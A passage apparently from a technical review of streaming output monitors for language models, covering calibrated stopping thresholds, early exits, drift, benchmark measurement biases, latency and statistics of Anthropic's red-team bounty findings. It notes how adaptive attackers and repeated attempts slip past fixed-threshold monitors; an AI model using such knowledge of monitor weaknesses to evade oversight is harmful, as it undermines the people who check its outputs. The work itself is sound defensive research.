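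| Dataset | Monitored text | Source of the score | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral 7B | A Qwen model trained to judge solution steps | Wrong final answer |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which testers try to elicit harm | Llama Guard, after each turn | A successful attack |
| FineHarm | Single responses | Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor, after each token | A harmful response |

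Schirmer and colleagues tested the simple threshold with a guarantee that holds on average and with one that holds with high confidence. They compared it with two versions of the e-valuator, one using Ville's threshold of 1/α and the other a calibrated threshold. Every method kept to the false alarm target except the e-valuator with Ville's threshold, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. This failure is expected when the ratio is only an estimate.

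On MATH, the version with Ville's threshold had the highest recall at strict targets, though partly by exceeding its limit. The calibrated e-valuator and the high-confidence threshold had similar recall. The simple thresholds raised their alarms after about half of the solution, much earlier than either e-valuator. (Each average covers only the errors that the monitor caught, which can make a monitor look faster than it is, as the next section explains.)

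The quality of the score mattered more than the stopping rule. The Streaming Content Monitor had been trained on the same kind of data as FineHarm. Its recall there was close to 100%, and the simple thresholds did best. On the red-team conversations, Llama Guard's recall stayed below 80%, and the calibrated e-valuator did best.

The score that takes the least computation did much worse. It uses the probabilities a language model already assigns to each token it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Schirmer and colleagues scored each step of Mistral's solutions by its least probable token, treating a step as more suspect the less probable that token was. Near a false alarm target of 30%, recall was about 50%, compared with over 90% when the Qwen model scored the steps. An operator who uses token probabilities instead of the Qwen model would therefore miss nearly half of what the Qwen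 model catches, and no choice of threshold would recover that loss at the same false alarm rate.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, whose calibrated score without the ratio had much lower recall. The verifiers may explain the difference. A good verifier rereads everything so far, so its latest score already summarizes the history and a ratio over past scores adds little. Combining scores should help more when single scores are noisy or coarse, which fits the red-team result. Neither paper tests this explanation. For screening, a simple threshold on the best available score looks like the right starting point, and an e-valuator is worth trying if that score is weak.

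Neither comparison covers false alarm rates as low as a large provider would need. The lowest target that Schirmer and colleagues discuss is 5%, about a hundred times the refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade. A monitor with excellent recall at 5% may catch far less at 0.05%, where the threshold depends on the few harmless outputs with the most extreme scores. Calibration at lower rates also requires more data. Sadhuka and colleagues reserve a tenth of the error target for the chance of an unlucky calibration set, and under that rule a target of 0.05% requires about 22,000 successful attempts to set the threshold.

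### Limiting the damage from stopping early

A monitor can stay within its false alarm limit and still lose accuracy by stopping early. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that reads an input piece by piece and stops when its confidence reaches a threshold. The method limits the accuracy gap, which is the share of cases that the classifier gets right with the full input but wrong at the point where it stops.

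A method called Learn then Test chooses the threshold. For each candidate, it calculates the probability of seeing no more gap errors than were observed if the true gap were above the limit. It starts with the strictest candidate and moves to more lenient ones until this probability exceeds δ, then keeps the last candidate that passed. Because the order is fixed, testing many thresholds doesn't require a stricter standard for each.

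A classifier can meet a limit on the average gap even when its early verdicts are bad. If 20% of cases stop early with a gap of 30%, and the rest stop later with a gap of 5%, the average is 10%. Ringel and colleagues therefore require that, for every time t, the average gap among all cases stopped by t stay below the limit. This requires a separate threshold for each time step. They find candidate thresholds on one half of the calibration data and test them on the other. The table shows results for two of their five time-series datasets, with a limit of 10% and a confidence of 99%.

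| Dataset | What the limit covers | Gap, earliest 20% of stops | Gap, all cases | Average share of input read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | Average only | 11.7% | 7.9% | 47% |
| ElectricDevices | Every stopping time | 3.0% | 7.5% | 55% |
| Crop | Average only | 17.1% | 8.6% | 58% |
| Crop | Every stopping time | 5.7% | 7.9% | 45% |

The stricter guarantee made stopping slower on ElectricDevices but faster on Crop, probably because separate thresholds for each step are more flexible than one for all. On a reading test, where the language model Vicuna-13B answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, the stricter guarantee raised the average share of the text read from 48% to 83%. But the weaker rule, which limits only the average gap, stopped many cases after the first tenth of the text, and the gap among its early stops was often above 10%.

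The guarantee on early stops is more relevant to output screening because those verdicts rest on the least text. It still doesn't cover a particular output or a single stopping time, and Ringel and colleagues note that useful guarantees of that kind are impossible without unrealistic assumptions. An accuracy gap also measures errors relative to the full classifier, so missing harm early doesn't count as an error if the classifier would have missed it after reading the whole output.

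*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to computation time. The method chooses the confidence at which an early-exit network may stop, so as to limit how much worse its verdicts are than the full network's. It subtracts cases where the early exit is right and the last exit is wrong, known as overthinking, so these count in favour of stopping. With 100 labelled calibration images and a limit of 5%, early exits may add at most four net errors on those images.

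On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, four networks needed an average of 61% fewer layers at that limit. The saving was 46% when the guarantee had to hold for 90% of calibration sets rather than on average. This difference shrank with 1,000 calibration images, so it comes partly from having little data.

Jazbec and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labels, because it compares the early verdict with the full network's verdict. This version can use the plentiful unlabelled outputs available in screening, but it is risky when harm is rare. In the invented table from the first section, the full classifier flags 189 of 10,000 outputs. An early exit that never flagged anything would disagree with it on only 1.9% of outputs, which is within a 5% limit. An operator setting the exit threshold τ of a polynomial probe or a larger classifier should therefore limit the errors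 on harmful and harmless outputs separately.

The simple counting rule also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the guarantee can fail badly when this condition is violated. False alarms always meet the condition, since raising θ can only remove flags, but early exits can violate it because of overthinking. *Fast yet Safe* relaxes the condition by proving that it is enough for the network to improve with depth on average, even if some individual verdicts get worse.

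When even the average gets worse, a different method is needed. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* uses Learn then Test because misleading text in the prompt can make later layers less accurate than earlier ones. Two papers from 2026 extend the counting rule. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases, the error can exceed its target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n), so a short list of candidates and a large calibration set keep the excess small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* proves a guarantee for any method whose chosen threshold is stable, meaning roughly that no single calibration case changes it much.

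Other recent work changes what the guarantee covers. *SAFE-KD* (2026) limits the error rate separately among the images that leave at each exit, so a low error rate at a late exit can't mask a high one at an early exit. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) controls when a language model stops reasoning about a problem. The model stops when its confidence reaches an upper threshold, or when its confidence grows too slowly to stay above a rising lower threshold, which suggests that it won't find the answer. A screening classifier that reasons in writing could use the lower threshold to send a case it is unlikely to resolve to a person before it uses its whole budget. Wang and colleagues also found that different measures of confidence needed very different thresholds for the same error rate, so an operator can't copy a threshold from one classifier to another.

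### What the guarantees assume

All the calibrated guarantees assume that the calibration outputs and the new outputs are random draws from the same pool. They also assume that the labels are correct. If another classifier supplied the labels, the guarantee limits the monitor's disagreement with that classifier, which may make the same mistakes as the monitor. An operator who tries twenty monitors on one calibration set and keeps the best has partly fitted the choice to that set, so the final threshold must be calibrated on fresh data.

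Ordinary changes in traffic break the first assumption. Suppose a monitor meets its target false alarm rate of 0.05%, and then a new product for chemistry teachers starts producing 2% of all harmless outputs. If the monitor flags every one of these, the overall rate rises to about 2.05%, 41 times the target. A new version of the monitored model can also raise an activation probe's false alarm rate, because the model's activations may have a different distribution even when users ask the same questions. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) makes a similar point about early exits, whose threshold has to change with the mix of inputs to stay optimal.

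An operator who can measure a shift in traffic can bound how much it raises the error rate. The total variation distance between two kinds of traffic is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. An error rate can't rise by more than this distance, so a 5% rate becomes at most 8% when the distance is 3 percentage points. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls by language models, found that violations under fixed thresholds grew with the distance. It suggests estimating the distance from recent records and recalibrating once the old threshold is likely to exceed its error limit. Separate thresholds for different roles in the tool calls were more reliable than a single one, with violation rates of 0.5–1.0% through nine stages of gradual change.

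If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new traffic can restore a guarantee without new labels. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* includes this correction. Another approach is to keep testing during use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) runs a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds, collecting evidence that acting at that threshold is safe. But it was designed for models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and a screening system rarely gets feedback on whether its decisions were correct.

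Adaptive users are a harder problem than drift because they look for the cases that the calibration set lacks. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, adaptive and previously unseen attacks evaded a single fixed threshold. Weighting old examples doesn't help against an attack that resembles none of them. Even the exact version of Ville's inequality gives no protection, since it limits alarms on harmless outputs but doesn't limit how many harmful ones are missed.

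A limit on false alarms can remain valid while attackers probe the system, because they don't write the ordinary users' requests. They do choose which harmful outputs the monitor sees, so a limit on missed harm is less reliable under attack, since it applies only to harmful outputs like those in the calibration set. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with 95% probability, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

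## How anytime monitors are measured

Two monitors that meet the same false alarm limit can differ in how early they raise alarms, how often they change their verdicts and how long they keep readers waiting. Accuracy on complete outputs, the usual way to compare classifiers, does not measure any of these differences.

### Six outputs and three checkpoints

In an invented example, a monitor scores six 300-token outputs, A to F, after 100, 200 and 300 tokens. A, B and C become harmful before the first checkpoint and the other three are harmless throughout, so the correct verdict on each output is the same at every checkpoint.

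| Output | Tokens before the harm | Score at 100 | Score at 200 | Score at 300 | Slowest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 ms |
| B, harmful | 80 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50 ms |
| C, harmful | 60 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 600 ms |
| D, harmless | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 ms |
| E, harmless | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 ms |
| F, harmless | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 ms |

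With a threshold of 0.5, all six final verdicts are correct, so accuracy on complete outputs is 100%. But in use, the monitor would have stopped E, a harmless output, at the first checkpoint and flagged C only after the last token.

A more useful figure is recall at a fixed false alarm rate, calculated for each budget:

recall by checkpoint k = harmful outputs with a score of at least θ by checkpoint k / all harmful outputs

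The threshold θ is the lowest one that keeps the false alarm rate over all three checkpoints within the limit. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, θ has to be just above 0.7, and recall is 33%, 67% and 67% at the three checkpoints. If the operator tolerates a false alarm on one of the three harmless outputs, θ falls to just above 0.4 and recall at the last checkpoint rises to 100%.

AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, can stay fairly high even when recall drops sharply at strict thresholds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Its recall was 80–95% when the harmless texts were ordinary instructions, but 15–31% when they were requests that only sound dangerous. AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.76–0.86. Similarly, Na found that the classifier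 without written reasoning kept far more recall at a strict false alarm rate than the one with it, although their overall accuracy was similar.

If something outside the monitor decides when it must answer, the operator needs an average over interruption times:

expected accuracy = p₁ × accuracy₁ + p₂ × accuracy₂ + p₃ × accuracy₃

where p_k is the probability that the interruption comes at checkpoint k. With the threshold at 0.5, accuracy is 50%, 83% and 100%. The average is 78% if the three times are equally likely, but 65% if the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Huang and colleagues point out that interruptions arriving at random at a constant rate have exponentially distributed waiting times, which makes short budgets more common than long ones. *Impatient DNNs* (2016) computed expected accuracy for image classifiers under several such distributions. When short budgets were common,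 taking the distribution into account during training improved the result by almost 10% on one dataset.

The number of tokens released before an alarm depends on both the monitor and how the operator displays text. If each token appears as soon as it is generated, readers see 80 harmful tokens of A, 120 of B and 240 of C, a mean of 147. If the operator holds each block of 100 tokens until its check is complete, they see 0, 20 and 140, a mean of 53.

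The reversal rate at a checkpoint is the share of verdicts there that differ from the final ones. Three of the six verdicts at 100 tokens are later reversed, and one of the six at 200 tokens is. Counting reversed flags separately from reversed passes is useful because a reversed flag means the monitor would have stopped an output that it later classified as harmless. To measure this, a tester has to keep running the monitor on recorded outputs after it flags them. A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a monitor is accurate, since one that passes every output at every checkpoint has a reversal rate of zero.

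Calibration also needs a separate figure for each checkpoint. The tester groups outputs by score, compares each group's mean score with its share of harmful outputs, and weights the gap by the group's size:

calibration error = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |mean score − share harmful|

When the scores are split into one group below 0.5 and one above, the calibration error is 0.28 at 100 tokens, 0.08 at 200 and 0.17 at 300. The error rises at 300 tokens, even though every verdict is correct, because the scores are too close to 0.5. The three flagged outputs are all harmful, but their mean score is only 0.8. An early-exit rule relies on the calibration of the early scores, so good calibration at the end doesn't show that the rule can be trusted.

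To find the p-th percentile of latency, the tester sorts the n measured times from fastest to slowest and takes the one at position p × n / 100, rounded up. In the example, the median is 40 ms, the mean 130 ms and the 95th percentile 600 ms. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own two-stage filter, shows a similar pattern. About 90% of requests need only the first stage, and the median is 53 ms, the mean 104 ms and the 95th percentile 571 ms.

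Per-check latency percentiles understate how many streamed outputs are affected by slow checks. If 10% of checks are slow, slow checks occur independently, and a monitor checks each output 16 times, 81% of outputs have at least one slow check.

### Detection delay and missed cases

Researchers often average detection delay only over the harmful outputs that a monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues use this formula:

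detection delay = mean of (steps before the alarm / total steps), over caught outputs only

Average detection time leaves out misses, so a monitor can look slower because it catches more. Suppose a test set has ten harmful outputs of equal length, five of them easy to recognise. Monitor X catches the five easy ones after 10% of the text and misses the rest. Monitor Y catches the same five equally early and four of the hard ones after 60%, so its average is about 32%, compared with 10% for X.

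| Measure | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 90% |
| Mean delay, caught outputs only | 10% | 32% |
| Mean delay, misses counted as 100% | 55% | 39% |

Monitor Y never flags an output later than monitor X does, but the usual measure makes Y look three times as slow. Counting a miss as a delay of 100% corrects this, because readers see all of a missed output. The corrected measure is the average share of a harmful output that readers see. If a dataset marks where the harm starts, the same calculation can start from that point.

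The bias affects published comparisons. Yu and colleagues report the average sentence number at which a monitor first detects harm, again for caught responses only. On WildGuardTest, this average is 8.22 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.25 for the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses, so GPT-5.5 appears slightly faster. But Qwen3Guard had caught 64% of the harmful responses after one sentence and 80% after six, while GPT-5.5 had caught 23% and 73%. GPT-5.5 also raised about twice as many false alarms.

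Yu and colleagues also report D_k, the share of all harmful responses caught within k sentences. This counts misses properly, and the values can be combined into an average delay. If every response not caught within six sentences counts as six, the mean is

1 + (1 − D₁) + (1 − D₂) + (1 − D₃) + (1 − D₄) + (1 − D₅)

With D₃ and D₅ estimated by interpolation, the corrected measure is about 3.6 sentences for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard has a clear lead on this measure, although the two tied on the original one.

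The same bias may have affected Schirmer and colleagues' finding that simple thresholds raise alarms earlier than e-valuators. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap on mathematics problems, because the high-confidence threshold and the calibrated e-valuator had similar recall there. The two may still have caught different errors, so comparing them only on errors that both caught would be more convincing.

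*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which tests early alarms for failing dialogues and AI agents, plots accuracy against earliness for many thresholds. To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary threshold, it scores each method by hypervolume, the area of the plot containing every combination of accuracy and earliness that the method matches or beats. But earliness again covers only cases with an alarm, so the area has the same bias, and part of it may come from thresholds that no operator would use.

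An alarm can also be early by chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares each monitor with random alarms calibrated to the same false alarm budget. If a failure begins four fifths of the way through a response, a random alarm comes before it about 80% of the time. An early-warning rate of 80% on such responses is therefore no evidence that a monitor can predict failures. The paper also measures lead time only over responses with an alarm, but interprets it alongside the detection rate.

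The unit of delay also matters because it can change which dataset a monitor seems faster on. Yu and colleagues' SentGuard needed an average of 2.6 sentences to catch a harmful response on WildGuardTest and 2.0 on BeaverTails, but as a share of the response, the delay was 5% on WildGuardTest and 27% on BeaverTails. Their figures for saved tokens imply that the alarm came after roughly 22 tokens in both datasets. The percentages differ because WildGuardTest's responses are longer. Tokens are the best unit for comparing how much readers see, while a share of the response is better for estimating how much generation an alarm saves.

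### Where harm begins

Measuring delay from the start of harm requires someone to mark where the harm starts. In the 813 Qwen responses that Kavumba and colleagues used, the mark covers a whole sentence, which usually opens with neutral words. An alarm a few tokens into that sentence may therefore come before the first harmful word.

A mistake in the label shifts the delay of every monitor on that response by the same amount, so it doesn't change which monitor raised an alarm first. But it can change how many alarms count as on time and make a correct alarm count as premature.

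*NExT-Guard* (2026) checked for premature alarms using 300 responses in which people had marked the harmful tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor both tended to raise alarms before the marked start, so some of the earliness in other tests may come from reacting to suspicious words. Neither monitor was trained mainly to forecast, which makes these early alarms hard to defend as predictions. The 300 responses were chosen because their harmful parts are easy to locate. The comparison covers the overall distribution of alarm positions, so a monitor could match that distribution and still raise its alarms at the wrong point in most responses.

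### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) presents SingStreamBench, a benchmark that marks where a response becomes unsafe by judging the text up to the end of each sentence. The report criticises FineHarm for labelling content words by rule. One part of SingStreamBench puts a long harmless passage before the harmful text to test whether background information or disclaimers delay the alarm. This part addresses a weakness of the 813 Qwen responses, nearly all of which turn harmful in the first sentence.

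*Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested three monitors on both benchmarks, including its own, ToRA, which is meant to add almost no computation to a model running on a user's computer. The table shows the results on the Qwen responses.

| Monitor | Recall, 5% false alarms | Median delay, 5% false alarms | Median delay, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
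| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

The gap in delay between ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream grows from 2 tokens to almost 9 under the stricter limit, although their recall still differs by no more than 1.5 points. Part of the gap may come from the alarm rules, since Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row and ToRA after one. A fair test of the classifiers would use the same rule for both.

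The order is different on SingStreamBench, where SingProbe has an AUROC of 98.6%, Qwen3Guard-Stream 94.5% and ToRA 92.8%. According to *Run One, Get Two*, the same language model marked the start of harm in this benchmark and labelled SingProbe's training data. People also checked the benchmark's labels, but SingProbe may still benefit from having been trained on that model's labels. The two tests also use different measures, so they don't establish a general ranking.

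*Kelp* (2025) introduced StreamGuardBench, which consists of outputs that language models generated live as the benchmark was built. This matters for activation probes because a model's activations may differ between reading another model's text and writing its own answer.

Small sets of harmless outputs make it impossible to measure the low false alarm rates that large providers need. The 813 Qwen responses are all harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 adds nothing to recall. Kavumba and colleagues' F1 of 97.5 is just their recall of 95.1% in another form:

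2 × 0.951 / (1 + 0.951) = 0.975

StreamSafe's test set has 683 safe conversations, so one false alarm produces a false alarm rate of 0.15%, three times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production-grade cascade. Yu and colleagues' percentages for XSTest are consistent with a set of 368 harmless responses. If so, SentGuard's 4.6% and Qwen3Guard-Stream's 3.8% differ by only three responses.

These streaming tests also replay fixed text, so nobody adapts to the monitor. *GLiGuard* (2026) and *Opir* (2026) measure how fast small guard classifiers process complete texts, but not how a delay in checking one piece of a stream affects the next piece.

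### Thresholds and unfamiliar data

Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a tester has 100 harmless outputs and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most one. The measured false alarm rate is 1%, but by the counting rule from the section on stopping rules, the expected rate on new outputs is 2/101, or about 2%. With 1,000 outputs and ten flags, the expected rate would be 11/1,001, or 1.1%. The error is largest for small test sets and strict false alarm limits.

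Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on validation data and tested the probes on prompts from other distributions. Long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks generated by an automated red team appeared only in the test data. The researchers calculated a separate error rate for each type of prompt, then took a weighted average. A good average alone could have hidden the failure on long prompts described earlier.

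A streaming test should separately vary the output's length, its subject and the position of the harm. If long outputs are mostly about programming, for example, a rise in false alarms could come from either the length or the subject.

### Weights, operations and time

Counting weights is the simplest way to compare the resources monitors use, but it is reliable only for similar designs. Oldfield and colleagues could use it to compare truncated versions of their polynomial because each weight adds about the same amount of computation, once per prompt. After the activations have been averaged, the full polynomial needs about 1.4 million multiplications for a prompt of any length, while a smaller probe with 100,000 weights needs 100 million if it runs on each of 1,000 tokens. The count also leaves out the extra computation for written reasoning, which uses the same weights again for every word.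 Weights that an early exit skips usually still take up memory.

Counting operations measures computation better but predicts time poorly. An activation probe needs many thousands of times fewer operations per token than an external classifier, by the calculation in the section on cheap scores. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* timed both on one graphics card and found that classifiers with 7 to 9 billion weights took 50–90 ms, while a probe added 4 ms to a model that was already running. The probe was only about 12 to 23 times faster, presumably because most of the 4 ms goes into collecting the activations. It took 26 ms when a model had to be run just to get the activations.

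*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) found that, on ordinary processors, memory access and software overhead determine how long a light classifier takes for a single request. Removing arithmetic operations from such a classifier may therefore save little time.

Batching, or processing several texts together, can also cancel most of the time saved by early exits. Suppose 80% of texts can leave a classifier halfway through, and the processor handles them in groups of eight. The number of operations falls by 40%. But if each group must wait for its slowest text, it finishes early only when all eight texts exit halfway, which happens 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The average time per group then falls by only 8%. Software can recover more of the savings by replacing texts that exit early with new ones.

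Batching affects the number of texts per second and the wait for each text differently. *Opir* reports both for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Classifier | Texts per second | Median latency |
|---|---|---|
| Opir-multitask-large | 50.5 | 25.7 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion weights | 62.2 | 97.6 ms |

Nemotron Safety Guard takes almost four times as long per text as the Opir model but processes more texts per second, probably because it handles several at once. It would therefore be better for an overnight review, and the Opir model for a live stream. By *Opir*'s own figures, only Opir-edge, at 9.25 ms, is at least ten times as fast as Nemotron by median latency, although *Opir* claims this for all four of its models.

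Users wait longer than the classifier alone takes to run. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the components of a prompt filter took 38 ms in total. The complete system had a median latency of 41 ms and a mean of 53 ms, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 ms.

Yu and colleagues estimated by simulation how much delay SentGuard's sentence buffer adds. An average response has 16 pieces of about 10 tokens, and a check takes 36 ms on average. SentGuard checks each piece while the model writes the next, so only the last check adds delay, as long as a piece takes longer than 36 ms to write. At 160 tokens per second, a piece takes 62.5 ms, so the total added delay is 36 ms, compared with 576 ms (16 × 36) if generation paused for every check.

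This figure covers the end of the response and excludes the wait for the first words. The reader sees nothing until the model has written the first piece and SentGuard has checked it. At 20 tokens per second, this wait takes over half a second, compared with about 50 ms to generate a single token.

The simulation also assumes that every check takes the same time. If 90% of checks took 10 ms and 10% took 270 ms, the mean would still be 36 ms, but at 160 tokens per second each slow check would hold up the text by 207.5 ms. By Yu and colleagues' formula, the 15 checks before the last would add about 311 ms on average, making the total delay nearly 350 ms instead of 36 ms.

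Kavumba and colleagues also report average decision times, which range from 2.4 to 9.5 ms, or 24% to 97% of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes per token. At the upper end, many individual decisions probably take longer than the model needs for a token, so a monitor that is fast enough on average could still fall behind.

### Rare findings in red-team tests

Attacks rarely succeed against a strong monitor, which makes strong monitors hard to compare. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid outside testers to look for weaknesses in four generations of Anthropic's safeguards. A high-risk finding is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

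If findings occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For x findings, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from L to U, where

P(x or more findings | L) = 2.5%

P(x or fewer findings | U) = 2.5%

For a single finding, L is 0.025 and U is 5.57. Dividing these by the number of queries gives an interval for the rate.

| System | Findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
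|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production-grade cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but the differences could still be real. For a direct comparison, two equally strong systems should share the findings in proportion to their queries. The previous generation and the production-grade cascade have 14 findings between them, and the cascade received 22% of their combined queries, so about three of the findings should be against it. One or none would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage cascade and 25% for the exchange classifier. So none of the three newer systems is clearly better than the previous generation when judged on its own count.

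Together, the newer systems had 8 of the 21 findings, over 993,000 queries. If all the systems were equally strong, about 12 would be expected. Eight or fewer would then occur by chance 4.5% of the time, or about 9% counting equally unlikely results in the other direction. This is weak evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger.

The counts are too low to rank the newer systems. With two and five findings, the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the two-stage cascade's to six times as high, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the two rates as matching. The production-grade cascade has the lowest measured rate, but one more finding would have raised it to 10.1 per million, above the other two.

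These intervals are too narrow, because the findings are unlikely to be independent. A tester who discovers one weakness may use it in several attacks, and each attack can take many queries to develop.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions before testing the two-stage cascade. It replaced four of the eight target questions, gave testers sample questions and grading criteria, and stopped charging queries against a credit allowance. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Better information and higher rewards probably made testers more effective, which would make the newer systems look weaker. Free queries may have encouraged testers to send more queries per finding, which would make those systems look stronger.

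The previous-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

The number of queries counted depends partly on the classifier. The count includes only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, which can bring more testers into the count and lower the classifier's rate of findings per query.

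Comparing discovery times is also inconclusive. The one finding against the production-grade cascade took a self-reported 30 hours, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. A minimum tends to fall as the number of findings grows, so a system with one finding has an advantage on this measure over a system with 13. The bounty results also don't cover every attacker. No bounty participant found an attack on the two-stage cascade that answered all eight questions in the required detail, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

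## When a partial verdict justifies action

The right response to a flag depends on how likely the flagged output is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be. An operator can't choose a response just from a guarantee that the monitor flags at most 0.05% of harmless outputs.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, given everything the monitor has read so far. C_false is the cost of intervening on a harmless output, C_miss is the cost of releasing a harmful one, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are

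intervene: (1 − p) × C_false

release: p × C_miss

Intervening has the lower expected cost when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a wrong intervention are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and at 999 times it falls to 0.1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, which someone has to set by deciding, for example, how many interrupted chemistry lessons are as bad as one usable weapons recipe.

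A running score has to be adjusted for the rate of harm in live traffic before it can be used as p. Suppose a classifier trained on data in which half the outputs were harmful gives a text a score of 0.9, well calibrated for that data. The odds of harm are then 9 to 1. In traffic where 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, and the probability of harm is about 0.09%. An operator who compared the raw score with a threshold of 5% would stop an output that is almost certainly harmless.

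The rule also assumes that intervening prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share r, because the reader has already seen the rest, the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss)

Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrong intervention. While all the harm is still preventable, intervening is justified if the probability of harm is above 5%. When only a fifth of the harm is still preventable, that threshold rises to 21%. A late alarm therefore needs stronger evidence than an early one, unless a wrong intervention also does less damage by then.

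### The value of waiting

The rule compares intervening now with releasing now. An operator who controls the display can also hold the text, let the model write another sentence, and then decide.

The company from the first section wants course material on email fraud. The model has written a sample scam email, which the operator is holding in a buffer, and the monitor estimates a 30% probability of harm. In this invented example, a wrong stop has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, so the threshold is 20% and the operator would stop the email under the basic rule.

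The next sentence will probably make the purpose clearer. Suppose that sentence looks harmful in 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. The table breaks down all the outputs that reach this point.

| Next sentence | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | New probability of harm | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks harmful | 27% | 7% | 79% | Stop |
| Looks harmless | 3% | 63% | 5% | Release |

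Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.70, and releasing now has an expected loss of 1.20. After a hold, the operator wrongly stops 7% of the outputs and wrongly releases 3%, for an expected loss of 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.19. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.70 − 0.19 = 0.51. If delaying the reader by one sentence adds a loss of 0.05, holding is clearly better than stopping now, even though 30% is above the threshold for stopping.

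The result changes if the reader sees the next sentence while the monitor waits for it. Let h be the share of the remaining harm that this sentence does. The 27% of outputs that the operator stops one sentence later then add 0.27 × 4 × h = 1.08h to the expected loss from waiting. Waiting no longer delays the reader, so the loss from delay drops out, and waiting beats stopping only if h is below about 47%. If the sentence contains most of what a fraudster needs, stopping at once is better.

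With a buffer and the same penalty for delay, the operator should release when p is below about 4%, stop when it is above about 65%, and hold in between. These limits work like Wald's two boundaries, except that they come from the penalties for mistakes and delay instead of target error rates. The calculation covers only the next sentence, so the option of holding again could widen the range. But holding is useless if nothing in the next sentence could change the decision. At 90%, even a harmless-looking sentence would lower p only to 50%, and the operator would still stop.

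SentGuard's "uncertain" verdict suits this middle range because Yu and colleagues let the operator choose whether it leads to further monitoring or an intervention.

### Stopping early or reading on

Stopping a harmful output early limits what readers see and saves the computation that the rest of the output would have used. When harm is rare, the saving is tiny, so the reason to stop early is almost entirely to limit what readers see. For example, if 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor stops each one after 18% of its text, the average for Li and colleagues' monitor, the operator saves about 0.008% of all generation.

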